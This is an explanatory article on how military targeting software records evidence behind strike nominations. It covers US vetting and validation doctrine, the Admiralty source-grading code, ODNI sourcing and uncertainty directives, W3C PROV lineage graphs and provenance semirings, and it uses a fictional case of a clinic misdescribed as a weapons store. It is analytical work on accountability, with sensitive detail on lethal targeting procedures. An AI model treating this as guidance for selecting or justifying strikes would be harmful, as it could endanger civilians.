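# Data lineage and evidence breakdowns in military targeting software

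## What a target nomination is and what its record can show

Targeting is the process by which armed forces choose what to attack and match a weapon or other means to it. A target nomination is a proposal by people, software or both to attack a specific person, object or place. Someone else, the reviewer, must check or approve the nomination before a strike. The reviewer may be a targeting officer, a military lawyer or a commander. Reviewers increasingly work with decision-support systems, software that gathers or ranks information or makes recommendations while a human keeps the formal decision. One of these, the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, drew on 179 data sources at US Central Command in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS.

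No reviewer can read 179 feeds, so reviewers see a symbol on a map, a summary, and perhaps a score. The records behind that summary determine whether they can find out what the nomination is based on while there is still time to reject it.

A fictional case shows the difficulty. A nomination proposes an attack on Building 14 as a weapons store, and four items support it:

- An image classifier, which is software that assigns labels to what appears in a picture, has produced a detection.
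- A human source has reported that the building holds weapons.
- A partner agency has sent a report to the same effect, which rests on the same human source.
- A facility record fits the description, but nobody has checked it for nine years.

An analyst has also written a note that the building is now a clinic, but the note is in another system and was never added to the nomination. The summary on the reviewer's screen reads "weapons store, four sources agree". The four sources are one machine detection, one person's account counted twice, and an old file entry.

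### From detection to approval

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), an instruction from the most senior US officers, sets out a target's path in eight steps, from the first nomination to the upkeep of target lists. As Aftergood noted in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (2016), the instruction warns in bold type that careless target development can, in extreme cases, damage US strategy. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) gives general doctrine for the same path. Newer editions have replaced both documents, but the Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026) still requires students to describe the stages of nomination and review, vetting, validation and prioritization.

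US doctrine uses the word "nomination" for two steps. A "target development nomination" opens the file on a possible target. A "target nomination" comes much later, when a command picks a target from an approved list and asks for an attack on it.

Doctrine also defines a target as something that performs a function for the adversary. (NATO uses a broader definition, and the United States has entered a formal reservation about it.) So at every stage, the factual question about Building 14 is what it does now.

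A nomination can begin with a detection, a report, or analysts breaking down an enemy system, such as air defence or fuel supply, to find its most important parts. Any US combatant command, service or agency may submit one. Analysts then develop the target by building an electronic folder of intelligence, planning and legal material and entering the serial numbers of source documents in a central database. Someone inside the command who is independent of the developers checks whether the folder meets the standard and returns it with comments if it does not, but a folder that meets the standard can still describe the wrong building.

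Vetting tests the intelligence itself. The command sends the file to the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (imagery and maps) and the National Security Agency (intercepted signals). Their analysts assess nine elements, including location, function and sourcing, and each agency returns one of four votes: concur, concur with comments, nonconcur or abstain. If an agency never answers, the command must not record an abstention, and staff must tell whoever validates the target that the vote is missing. The routine deadline is 10 working days for a batch of about 20 candidates, which an expedited request shortens to 48 hours.

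Each agency votes on the intelligence it produces within its own discipline. This is a weak point for Building 14, because two agencies could both concur while relying on the same informant, and a reader could not tell from the votes alone. An agency that held the clinic note could vote nonconcur, but only if the person casting the vote knew about it.

Building 14 might also go unvetted. In their 2016 instruction, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that the importance of vetting "cannot be overstated", though they let commanders skip it at greater risk. In 2018 they called vetting optional. They wanted it for targets with a high risk of mischaracterization or with possible civilian as well as military use, because vetting every target would strain the agencies and take effort away from those cases. The 2018 text also says that the agencies' responses do not limit a commander's authority to attack.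 There is a reasonable argument for each approach, but selective vetting requires somebody to suspect that a target is risky before anyone looks closely, and Building 14's summary screen shows no sign of risk.

In validation, operations staff and lawyers assess whether forces may attack the target and whether attacking it would serve the commander's objectives. A legal adviser makes a recommendation under the law of war and the rules of engagement, and the joint force commander, or a senior officer with delegated authority, decides. This happens twice, first for planning and then for attack. A valid target may go on a restricted list, which sets conditions on how or when forces may strike it. Protected places such as hospitals and schools go on a no-strike list, and a working clinic would ordinarily belong there too. But the lawyer relies on the description that intelligence staff supply,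 so if they describe a clinic as a "weapons store", the lawyer can apply the law correctly and still clear an attack on it.

Final approval covers a whole list of targets, which staff draft by merging nominations from different parts of the force and ranking them by priority. The commander can approve, reject or change the list. Before the approval meeting, targeting staff condense each "extensive, detailed" folder into a short brief, and the commander normally hears only a summary of the resulting plan, so the person with the most authority to stop a strike tends to see the least of the original evidence.

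After approval, staff are supposed to keep the file current. Each command limits how old the supporting intelligence may be, and a target whose intelligence is older than that comes off the list until it passes vetting and validation again. Building 14 might still stay on the list, because the limit applies to the description of the target as a whole. A recent detection could arguably satisfy it while the facility record stays nine years old.

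All of this describes deliberate targeting, which works from plans. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up during current operations, usually within a 24-hour period. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same rigour in both, but accept that staff may know a dynamic target in less detail when the attack goes ahead.

### Where it came from, how it got here, how much it counted

Provenance is information about where a piece of data came from and who or what produced it. The serial numbers in the US target database provide only limited provenance. A serial number would lead the reviewer to the partner agency's report on Building 14, but the reviewer would also need the report's history to learn that it came from a particular human source.

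A lineage graph is a provenance record that joins such histories into a network. It links each output to the inputs and processing steps behind it, so a reviewer can trace the nomination back to a photograph or a conversation. On a full graph of Building 14, the lines from the two human reports would meet at one person. That person is a shared ancestor, meaning a single original source behind several reports that look independent.

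In *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), Anneken, Burkart, Jeschke and colleagues call the wider aim traceability, by which they mean that the user should understand both a result and the process that led to it. They work for the defence-sensor maker HENSOLDT and the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB. They concede that traceability is hard to achieve because decision-support systems often stack neural networks and rule-based software in layers, and users need an account of each layer and of the combination.

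The graph does not show how much each item mattered. Evidence decomposition is any method that divides the support for a conclusion among the items or sources behind it. Suppose the software assigns 40 points out of 100 to the classifier's detection, 25 to each of the two human reports, and 10 to the facility record. The detection is the largest contribution by item, but the informant behind both reports is the largest by source, with 50 points. A reviewer who saw only the breakdown by item would probably direct the hardest questions to the wrong people.

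An evidence ledger lists the items for and against a nomination, each with its source, date, grade and weight. Its advantage is the "against" column, where the clinic note belongs. An empty column might lead a reviewer to ask whether anyone had looked for evidence against the nomination, but someone still has to find the note and enter it.

### Checking before a strike, investigating after one

Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, define an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically against pre-existing standards. They distinguish auditability from transparency, which concerns what information is available, and from explainability, which concerns whether people can understand how a system works. They argue that outsiders can audit even an opaque system if its documentation, data trail and logs are good enough. They write about AI in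 general, and warn that when auditors arrive only after deployment, remedies come late and harm may spread in the meantime.

Timing matters more in targeting because a strike cannot be undone. Audit before approval means checking a nomination against its evidence while someone can still stop the attack. The reviewer who gives final approval often has minutes or hours. Agencies that vet planned targets have longer, but a batch of 20 in 10 working days still means two candidates a day on top of the analysts' other work. The reviewer therefore needs to see the few facts that would change the decision before anything else.

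After a strike, investigators reconstruct what people knew, what the screen showed them and what they decided. They have weeks to interview the analyst, search the other system and compare versions of a file, as they would after a case like the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. For Building 14, they would find that somebody in the organisation knew about the clinic but the reviewer did not. By then, they can only explain the strike and perhaps prevent another one.

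A record that works well for a reviewer can be nearly useless to an investigator, and vice versa. A log of every query and click would help an investigator but give a reviewer far too much to read. A good summary screen could help the reviewer, but an investigator would have no record of it unless someone saved what it displayed. Retention rules also affect what an investigator can find. In the 2016 instruction, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told commands to delete target lists from the live database once a newer plan replaced the old one, and barred them from using that database for historical lists. Commands could save old lists offline. Deleting the lists makes sense for planners, who do not want obsolete targets in front of them, but an investigator may then depend on someone having kept a copy.

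### Four properties that come apart

A good record of a nomination has four separate properties. It is complete if it contains everything relevant, including evidence against the nomination. It is faithful if it accurately describes what people and software did to produce the nomination. It is readable in the time available if the reviewer can absorb what matters before the deadline. It is unaltered if nobody has changed or removed anything since it was created.

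Building 14's record is incomplete because it lacks the clinic note. The note played no part in the nomination, so even a perfect lineage graph of the nomination would leave it out. Finding it requires a search for what should have been used, which is a separate task from tracing what was. A record can also be complete and have none of the other properties. This would happen if someone copied every image, message and note about the building into a 3,000-page folder, with a cover sheet that gave reasons unrelated to the nomination and that staff later reworded.

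The shared source makes the record unfaithful. The line "Four sources agree" describes corroboration that never took place, because the partner agency passed on what one person had said. This could also be called a gap, since a link is missing, but the line leaves the reviewer believing something false, not just knowing too little. A faithful record can still describe a faulty calculation. If the software really did add 25 points for each report, a breakdown with two entries of 25 is an accurate account of a bad sum. A faithful record can also fail in every other respect. For example, a long printout might show exactly how the classifier computed its score but cover only one item out of four, and an analyst might have overwritten a mistake in it. The printout is now accurate, but nobody can tell what it looked like when the reviewer had it.

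The main problem with the nine-year-old facility record is readability. The date of the last check is in the file, but it is several pages below the summary, where a reviewer with ten minutes and other nominations waiting is unlikely to reach it. The summary line is easy to read, but it omits the clinic and miscounts the sources, and someone could have typed it over an earlier, more cautious version.

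None of the three defects affects the last property. Nobody has tampered with Building 14's file, and a sealed log would preserve the miscounted sources and the buried date unchanged, however long and unreadable the log became. This property would be at risk if someone copied the clinic note into the folder after a strike without recording when it was added. The folder would be more complete, but an investigator would wrongly conclude that the reviewer had seen the note and approved the attack anyway.

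## Grading sources and reports in intelligence work

Intelligence staff recorded the quality of their evidence long before software began to assemble nominations. The best-known method is the Admiralty Code, also called the NATO scale, a two-character grade that defence and security organisations have used since the 1940s. US intelligence agencies also have written rules for citing sources and stating uncertainty. A nomination's record could follow most of these practices, although officials designed them for reports that one person writes and another reads.

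### A letter for the source and a number for the report

Whoever grades a report gives it a letter from A to F for the reliability of the source and a number from 1 to 6 for the credibility of the information. The US Army's version, which the encyclopedia article *Intelligence source and information reliability* reproduces, runs roughly as follows:

| Letter | The source | Number | The information |
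|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reliable: no doubts, and a history of complete reliability | 1 | Confirmed: logical, consistent with other information, and independent sources confirm it |
| B | Usually reliable: minor doubts, mostly valid information in the past | 2 | Probably true: logical and consistent, but without confirmation |
| C | Fairly reliable: doubts, but some valid information in the past | 3 | Possibly true: reasonably logical, agrees with some other information |
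| D | Not usually reliable: significant doubts, though some past information was valid | 4 | Doubtful: possible but not logical, with nothing else on the subject |
| E | Unreliable: a history of invalid information | 5 | Improbable: illogical, and other information contradicts it |
| F | Unknown: too little information to judge the source | 6 | Unknown: no basis for judging the information |

F and 6 mean that the grader doesn't have enough information to judge, so they are not the worst grades. A new informant gets an F and may turn out to be excellent. NATO's wording differs a little from the Army's. In its 2003 standard on intelligence reports, which Dragos copied out for a research forum, an A source is "tried and trusted", and a B source has succeeded in the past but still leaves some doubt.

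Graders are supposed to judge the letter and the number separately, because a source's reliability doesn't determine whether a particular report is true. A reviewer would want to know, for example, that an A5 report comes from a source with a perfect record but contradicts other information on file. *The Admiralty Code / NATO 6x6 System*, by pangearesearch, explains that B2, a more ordinary grade, means the source has a strong record and the report is consistent with other reporting, but nobody has independently confirmed it.

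### What graders and readers do with the scale

In practice, people do not seem to judge a source's reliability and the information's credibility separately. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments on the code with 74 intelligence analysts and 175 non-experts, and reviewed earlier research, including US Army work going back to 1968. People who assign the grades tend to avoid mixed pairs, such as high reliability with low credibility. A 1978 Army study suggested that graders may use the source's reliability as a cue for the information's credibility, but not the reverse. Kelly and colleagues cite Samet's *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (1975), a study for the Army Research Institute, as further evidence that analysts may not judge the two scales independently.

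Matching grades can occur even when everyone grades well. Reliable sources presumably send more accurate reports, so B2 ought to be more common than B5. The one-way cue from letter to number is more worrying. If a grader chooses the number by looking at the letter, the second character mostly repeats the first, but the reader will take it for a separate check.

Irwin and Mandel (2019), in *Improving Information Evaluation for Intelligence Production*, also criticised the criteria as imprecise. The scale does not specify, for example, how often a "usually reliable" source has to be right. Most sources reportedly end up at B2, and Irwin and Mandel suggested this is because the grade presents the information as valuable without making the grader look overconfident or uncritical.

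Mandel, Irwin, Dhami and Budescu (2023) tested how professional analysts interpret the grades, in two experiments with 25 and 27 participants. They varied the letter and the number across all six levels and asked the analysts how likely the information was to be accurate. As the letter and the number moved further apart, the analysts agreed less with one another and were less consistent with their own earlier answers. The samples were small, though each analyst judged dozens of combinations. If the result holds more widely, readers interpret the grades least consistently on mixed reports like A5, which are the main reason for having two scales.

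### Citing what a judgment depends on

Two characters cannot tell a reader where a report came from. The US rules for that are in ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, better known as Intelligence Community Directive 206. (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies.) Analysts have these main tools:

- A source reference citation is a numbered endnote. Analysts must write one whenever the text cites a source directly or a specific judgment depends on one. It gives the originator, the date and an identifier that lets a reader retrieve the document, and it should point to the most original source in usable form.
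- A source descriptor is a short account of one source's quality. It can cover the source's access, motives and possible bias, the risk of deception, and whether the information is still current.
- A source summary statement assesses the sources together, including which ones matter most and which ones meaningfully corroborate or contradict each other.

ODNI requires the citations but only "strongly encourages" the summary statement, which is probably what Building 14's reviewer needed most. An accurate one might read: "This nomination rests mainly on one informant, whose account reached us by two routes. An image classifier also labelled the building a weapons store. Nobody has checked the facility record for nine years." A reviewer could read that in ten seconds and would find it hard to reconcile with "four sources agree".

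The "most original source" rule might not expose the double-counted informant, because a fully compliant citation could stop at the partner agency. If that agency is a foreign service, the endnote can give its country as the originator. Analysts can also omit details that would make the endnote more highly classified than the main text.

The endnotes would not reveal the missing clinic note either. ODNI wants sourcing without "exhaustive source listings", and analysts may not add references just to show how widely they searched. This keeps reports readable, but a reviewer cannot tell from the endnotes whether anyone checked the system that holds the note.

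An agency can also issue a product without full sourcing when a crisis or a time-sensitive or unit-level military operation makes full sourcing impractical, and reissue a complete version as soon as feasible, within 30 days at most. For a dynamic target, the full sourcing could arrive weeks after the strike, when only investigators could use it.

### Likelihood and confidence

A companion document, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), or Directive 203, covers uncertainty. Its origins go back to the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. The National Intelligence University (2024) recounts that the estimate contained confidence language that nobody had explained. Congress responded in 2004 by requiring reviews of whether analysts properly express uncertainty, and ODNI issued the first version of the directive in 2007.

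Directive 203 separates two things that people often run together. Likelihood is the chance that something is true or will happen. Analysts must express it in set terms, each tied to a range:

| Term | Range |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

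Confidence describes the basis for the judgment, such as the quantity and quality of the sources and how well the analyst understands the topic. To avoid confusion, analysts must not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. For Building 14 they might write: "The building is likely a weapons store. We have low confidence in this judgment because it depends heavily on one informant." A screen that showed only "70%" would give the likelihood but not the confidence. The reviewer could not tell whether the estimate came from ten independent sources or from one person, and a single new fact could change an estimate based on one person far more.

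Analysts also have to distinguish evidence from assumptions, acknowledge significant contrary information and assess plausible alternatives. An obvious alternative is that Building 14 used to be a weapons store and is now something else. An analyst who had to write that down might well have looked for evidence of the building's current use.

It is less clear how closely analysts follow the rules. An analyst who has written and edited thousands of assessments claims in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage used the Directive 203 probability framework, because analysts prefer words like "likely" to percentages. This is one person's experience. The criticism is also partly misplaced, since "likely" is one of the directive's own terms and analysts do not have to give a number with it. But if an analyst writes "likely" without the directive's 55–80% range in mind, a reader who looks the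 word up in the table will think the estimate is more precise than the analyst intended.

### The rules for AI-generated material

Directives 203 and 206 are both from January 2015. ODNI has since made minor amendments to Directive 203. In July 2026, both directives were still on ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* page and in the Federation of American Scientists' list of the same name. Neither has specific rules for citing a model's output. ODNI has dealt with AI in two later documents.

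ODNI signed Intelligence Community Standard 206-01 in December 2024. It sets out how intelligence officers should cite AI-generated reporting, including the output of classification models and generative AI, as Federal News Network reported. According to Pangea Research, a publisher of guides to intelligence practice, the standard treats an AI tool as a source. A citation should give details such as the training data, accuracy rate and confidence threshold, because the same model can produce different results with different settings. Zubic's checklist for practitioners, *ICS 206–01*, also lists the model version, precision and recall. Precision is the share of a model's detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that it finds.

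These are sensible questions to ask about Building 14's classifier, but the standard covers only public and commercial information and the intelligence analysts derive from it. It would apply if the classifier had examined a commercial satellite image, but apparently not if it had examined military drone video.

The other document, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), known as Directive 505, does not have that gap. It requires agencies to tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, for example with a watermark, unless operational or security considerations prevent it. Agencies must also keep data traceable from an AI system's inputs to its outputs "to the maximum extent practicable" and, where relevant, design AI so that staff can follow Directives 203 and 206. Directive 505 is broader than the citation standard but much less specific, since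 a watermark reading "AI-generated" could satisfy the notice requirement without showing the reviewer how often the model is wrong. The directive binds the intelligence agencies, and it is unclear how far it applies to targeting software that a military command runs itself.

More rules may follow. Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* reported in March 2026 that ODNI was working on a policy framework and accompanying standards. The July list from FAS showed no newer directive on AI.

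### Grading Building 14

Suppose the human source has been right most of the time, which earns a B. The report is plausible and fits the old facility record, but nobody has confirmed it, so the grade is B2.

The partner agency's report is harder to grade. The agency may have an excellent record, and staff who grade the agency instead of its informant would give it an A. The two reports also appear to confirm each other. A 1 requires confirmation from independent sources, but staff who do not know that both reports have the same origin could raise both numbers to 1. The reviewer would then see a B1 and an A1 where there should be a single B2. Graders are supposed to check independence before awarding a 1, but the finished grade does not show whether they did.

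If the facility record was rated A2 when it was last verified, it would still be an A2 today, because the code has no character for age. Directive 206 handles age better. Analysts should write a source descriptor when the date of the information differs significantly from the date of the document, and the descriptor can cover factors such as "age and continued currency". Software could do part of this automatically with a staleness flag, which warns that nobody has checked a record within a set period.

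If somebody found the clinic note and added it to the file, the informant's report would no longer be consistent with the other information. A credibility rating of 3 or worse would then make more sense than its 2, even though the informant had said nothing new. A credibility rating therefore depends on what else was in the file when someone assigned it.

### A classifier has no natural grade

The "source" of the fourth item is not obvious. The camera may deserve an A, since it recorded the scene accurately, even though the software's label is wrong. If the classifier is the source, its letter would have to be based on its history, and test results are the nearest thing it has to one. Pangea Research makes this comparison, treating the model's accuracy rate as its reliability and the training data as its access.

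The comparison fails because a classifier's record depends heavily on where people use it. A hypothetical classifier finds 90% of weapons stores and wrongly flags 5% of other buildings. In a military district where 200 of 1,000 buildings are weapons stores, it flags 180 of them and 40 other buildings, so about 82% of its detections are correct. In a town where only 10 of 1,000 buildings are weapons stores, it flags 9 of them and about 50 other buildings, so about 15% are correct. The same software might deserve a B in the district and a D in the town. Updating the model would also make some of its record out of date.

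The classifier cannot supply the credibility number either, because credibility depends on whether other information agrees. A detection score of 0.91 means "very likely" in the terms of Directive 203 only if testers have found that about 91 in 100 such detections are correct under similar conditions. Two detections by the same model, like two reports that trace back to one informant, add less support than they seem to, because a model that mistakes stacked medical crates for ammunition one day will probably do so again the next.

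A cautious grader might choose F6, which would honestly report that neither the source's reliability nor the report's accuracy can be judged. But the analysts whom Mandel and colleagues tested placed "cannot be judged" between the favourable and unfavourable grades, so a reviewer might misread F6 as a lukewarm endorsement. Stating how often the model has been wrong on similar buildings would be more useful, if anyone has measured it.

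### From finished reports to live records

ODNI defines the terms in these standards broadly, although it may not have had self-updating software in mind. Under Directive 206, an analytic product can be a database or an interactive publication, and a source can be a single data record. ODNI has also published a machine-readable format for source citations, partly so that collectors can analyse how often analysts use their data. Software could therefore plausibly record the originator, date and identifier of every item behind a nomination, probably more reliably than a tired analyst would.

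The bigger difficulty is that a nomination keeps changing, whereas an agency reviews an analytic product, releases it and keeps it as a document of record. The data behind a nomination may change between the time the reviewer opens it and its approval, so an endnote could lead to a newer detection than the one the reviewer saw. Saving a fixed copy at approval would solve much of this. ODNI already requires agencies to preserve changeable sources, such as web pages, for at least a year, although an inquiry into a strike could easily take longer.

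Credibility grades need to be updated as well as saved, because each one depends on everything else in the file, and a new report could make several old grades wrong. With paper files, people rarely have time to regrade. Software could improve on this by prompting them, but it could not safely assign a 1 without knowing where each report originally came from.

Staff also have to judge whether an informant is lying or has a grudge, and hundreds of nominations may be waiting. They would probably grade a few items carefully and accept a default for the rest. If most sources already get a B2 when people choose the grade, a default would probably produce even more B2s, and a reviewer who saw B2 beside every item would soon stop looking at the column.

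## Lineage graphs: recording how data became a nomination

A lineage graph can record that Building 14's two human reports came from one person, if someone knows this and enters it. PROV, a family of standards from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), is a widely adopted vocabulary for such graphs. It is meant for any subject and contains nothing specific to targeting.

### Building 14 as a graph

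In W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), the document that defines the model, an entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as an image, a report or a building. An activity is something that happens over a period of time and acts on entities, such as running a classifier. An agent is a person, organisation or piece of software that bears some responsibility for an entity or an activity. Four relations do most of the work:

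| Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| used | An activity began to make use of an entity | The classifier run used an image |
| wasGeneratedBy | An activity produced a new entity | The classifier run produced the detection |
| wasDerivedFrom | One entity affected the making of another | The partner agency's report draws on the informant's account |
| wasAttributedTo | An agent bears responsibility for an entity | The account came from the informant |

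An analyst or a program could build the graph of Building 14 in five steps:

1. Enter the image and the classifier run. The run used the image and generated the detection, which the graph attributes to a particular version of the classifier.
2. Enter the informant as an agent and the informant's account as an entity. The first human report derives from that account.
3. Enter the partner agency's report. It derives from the same account, so it gets a line to the existing node and no new informant appears.
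4. Enter the facility record, which someone's check of the building generated nine years ago.
5. Enter the drafting of the nomination as an activity that used all four items, and draw a derivation from the nomination to each of them.

Leaving out the activities, the result looks like this:

```
nomination
 ├─ detection ──────── image
 ├─ human report ────┐
 ├─ partner report ──┴─ informant's account ── informant
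 └─ facility record ── check nine years ago
```

Four lines lead back from the nomination, but they end at only three origins because two of them meet at the same informant's account. If the informant had spoken to the two agencies on separate occasions, there would be two accounts, and those two lines would meet one step further back, at the informant.

The lines meet only if both agencies use the same identifier for the informant, and agencies guard their informants' identities closely. But the identifier doesn't have to be a name. In one of W3C's examples, the graph uses only identifiers to refer to emails that only W3C members can open. Two agencies could do the same with a code such as "source 4471". PROV also has a relation for linking two entries that describe the same thing, but somebody with access to both files would first have to recognise the match.

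Deciding what counts as a derivation also takes judgment, because PROV does not specify how to tell whether something an activity used contributed to what it produced. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The activity used the paint and produced a painting, but the painting does not derive from that paint. Similarly, an analyst might open the facility record while drafting the nomination and then ignore it. Software that treated every opened file as a source would overstate the support for the nomination.

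### Tables, rows and single values

The graph's usefulness depends on what its nodes represent, and W3C leaves that choice to whoever builds the graph. *Relational Database Data Lineage Ontology* (Dutkiewicz, Misiorek and Wrembel, 2026) distinguishes four levels for databases: tables, columns, rows and single values.

Suppose the nomination contains the line "Function: weapons store". A graph of tables would show that nominations draw on the table of facility records, but this is true of every nomination in the system, so it cannot help with this one. A graph of columns has the same problem. A graph of rows would be much better because it would lead to Building 14's record, but the fields in a record can differ in age. If somebody corrected the building's coordinates last month, the whole record would have last month's date, and a reviewer could reasonably assume all of it was recent. Only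 a graph of single values would show that the coordinates are a month old and the function is nine years old.

Many tools record much less than this. *In-Memory Indexing and Querying of Provenance in Data Preparation Pipelines* (2025) describes some that log the operating system's file reads and writes, which are hard to relate to the steps of a data pipeline, and others that track only whole files.

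### Why, where and how

Database researchers have defined more exactly what it means for one record to contribute to another. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) explains the main notions with a small travel database. One table lists agencies and their phone numbers, and another lists tours. A user asks for every agency that offers boat tours, and the answer includes BayTours, which has two.

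The simplest explanation is a flat list of everything that contributed, in this case the agency's record and both tours. Why-provenance is more precise and gives each set of records that would have been enough to produce the result. Researchers call these sets witnesses. BayTours has two, its agency record with the first tour and its agency record with the second. Where-provenance traces each value to the place the database copied it from, so the phone number leads back to the phone field of the agency's record. How-provenance describes how the records combined, including whether any contributed more than once.

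For Building 14, where-provenance would probably be the quickest of the three to use. If the words "weapons store" on the screen came from the nine-year-old record, a reviewer could learn that with one click.

Cheney and colleagues show that two queries that always return the same answers can have different provenance. For example, an agency's name appears in both travel tables, and where-provenance leads to whichever table the programmer named in the query. The label "weapons store" could likewise appear in both the facility record and the informant's report. It would seem recent if the software copied it from the report, and old if the software copied it from the record. Where-provenance gives the history of a piece of text, which can differ from the history of the belief that the text expresses.

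### What survives without the informant

*Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) introduced a compact notation for how-provenance. Each source record gets a letter. Multiplication means that records were used together, and addition means that either one would be enough. The result is a polynomial without subtraction.

Suppose the software nominates a building whenever a detection coincides with at least one other item that places weapons there. Let *d* be the detection, *a* the first human report, *b* the partner agency's report and *f* the facility record. The support for the nomination is:

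*da* + *db* + *df*

Both reports come from the informant, *h*, so *h* can replace *a* and *b*:

*dh* + *dh* + *df* = 2*dh* + *df*

The 2 is the double counting, now visible. To find out what happens if a source turns out to be worthless, set its letter to zero:

| Withdrawn | What is left | Does the nomination survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Informant | *df* | Yes, on the detection and the nine-year-old record |
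| Facility record | 2*dh* | Yes, on the detection and one person |
| Informant and facility record | 0 | No |
| Detection | 0 | No |

Under this rule, the nomination can stand without the informant but not without the detection, so a reviewer with ten minutes should start with the image. A flat list of *d*, *h* and *f* would not show this difference. Green and colleagues give an example of two query results that depend on the same two records, *r* and *s*, but have different polynomials, 2*s*² + *rs* and 2*r*² + *rs*. Both results would have the same flat list, but if *r* proves unreliable, only the first still holds.

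Why-provenance would also be enough to answer the survival question for Building 14, since its witnesses are {*d*, *h*} and {*d*, *f*}. The polynomial adds the number of ways the rule can reach its conclusion. Setting every letter to 1 gives the total, 3, and the coefficient shows that two of those ways depend on the same person.

Withdrawing a source was one of the method's original purposes. Green and colleagues told a workshop in June 2007 that they wanted to set conditions on which sources to trust and to carry deletions through a network of databases that share data. A targeting organisation that discovered the informant was lying could likewise use lineage to trace forwards from the informant to every other nomination that needs reconsidering, including any that commanders had already approved.

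The method suits explicit rules like the one above, but many decision-support systems add up weighted scores or use a neural network. In those systems, removing a source lowers a number instead of switching a nomination off. The original algebra also has no subtraction, so a new item can add support but never take it away. It therefore cannot express a rule such as "nominate unless a record shows a protected use", and this polynomial could not account for the clinic note even if somebody linked it to the nomination.

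### Where lineage breaks

The graph above assumes that every step left a record. In practice, several common steps break the chain or make it misleading.

The facility database lists the place as Building 14, the image has coordinates, and the informant may have described "the long building behind the market". Before these records are merged, a person or matching software has to decide whether they all refer to the same building. If they are wrongly matched, the evidence can concern a different building even when every later link is accurate. It is safest to record the merge as a separate activity, with a time and a responsible agent, and to keep the original records separate so that a reviewer can question the match and staff can undo it.

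Buneman and Tan, in *Data Provenance*, trace their interest in the subject to curated databases, which people edit extensively by hand. Intelligence files are also heavily edited by hand. A common way to track text is to store a hash, a short code computed from the content, but even a small edit changes the hash and breaks the link to the original. *OriginBlame* (2026), which tracks the origins of AI training data, can repair some of these links. In a test that edited 10% of the text, deleted 5% and added 5% new lines, matching hashes recovered 85–87% of the original lines. Searching for lines with similar meaning raised the total to 96–98%, and people had to track the rest by hand.

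These are good results, but relying on similarity is risky when one word changes the meaning. A tool might well link "the building is not in use as a store" to the source of "the building is in use as a store".

A lineage graph can lose a link when someone exports a table, pastes it into a slide and retypes a line of the slide into another database. Dutkiewicz and colleagues call such missing links "broken lineage" and attribute them to complex transformations, temporary tables and undocumented processing. They train a neural network to predict them. In tests with 730 simulated transformations of a sample business database, the network predicted links better when given a richer description of the tables. Predicted links could help an investigator decide where to look, but a reviewer's screen should distinguish them from recorded ones. A wrong guess about where a report came from could make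 two reports appear to share a source when they don't, or hide a source they do share.

**Model inference.** Some image processing is easy to trace. *Fast Capture of Cell-Level Provenance in Numpy* (Zhao and Krishnan, 2025) describes a program that smooths an image and then marks unusually bright spots. Their tool can trace each spot back to the small group of pixels that produced it. Zhao and Krishnan note that when a step's workings are hidden, the simplest assumption is that every input contributes to every output. For Building 14's classifier, this means the detection derives from the entire image. That is true but does not help a reviewer who wants to know whether ammunition crates or a shadow triggered the detection. The graph can still record which image and which model version produced it.

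If a language model writes the summary "weapons store, four sources agree", the graph can list the four documents the model received, but none of them contains the phrase "four sources agree", so where-provenance cannot trace it to an original location. Tools like *OriginBlame* would also struggle, because their automatic matching misses heavily rewritten text. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore treats ordinary lineage as only the first stage of a longer chain, which runs from the source through retrieval, inference and memory to a decision and the resulting action.

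### A map of the breaks in a real system

Bekavac and Mayer (2026) mapped the breaks in data lineage in the system that chooses which posts users see on the social network X. Like targeting software, it ranks items for people to look at, and there appears to be no comparable public study of targeting software itself. X has published much of the system's code. Bekavac and Mayer started from the finished timeline and traced each decision back through about 615,000 lines of code until they reached its origin or could go no further.

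They found 13 dead ends, where running code depends on something that X did not release. They also sorted components into four classes:

| Class | What an auditor can see |
|---|---|
| Fully inspectable | The logic and the values it uses |
| Parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the values it uses in operation |
| Interface only | That the system calls a component and what it returns, but not how it works |
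| Opaque | Only a name |

The ranking models are interface-only, and so are the labels, such as "spam" or "low quality", that X's language model, Grok, attaches to posts. An auditor can see a filter that removes posts labelled as spam but cannot find out how Grok decides which posts are spam. A military reviewer would have much the same problem if a contractor's classifier returned only the words "weapons store" and a score.

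X generates each Grok label once and stores it, but running the model again on the same post may produce a different label. More disclosure would not solve this problem, which Bekavac and Mayer also call a new category of provenance failure. A fixed copy of a nomination, saved at approval, should therefore include each model's version, input and exact output.

The released code also contained 36 references that looked like dead ends but belonged to old code that the current product no longer reaches. An out-of-date diagram of a targeting system could mislead an auditor in the same way, so lineage should come from records of what ran. Bekavac and Mayer could not use such records because they had only the code, without X's live settings. They also did not analyse the rewritten version that X published in January 2026. A military auditor could in principle demand more access.

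### What a complete graph would still leave out

A lineage graph shows which recorded inputs contributed to a nomination. It does not show whether those inputs were true, and it omits anything that nobody connected to the graph.

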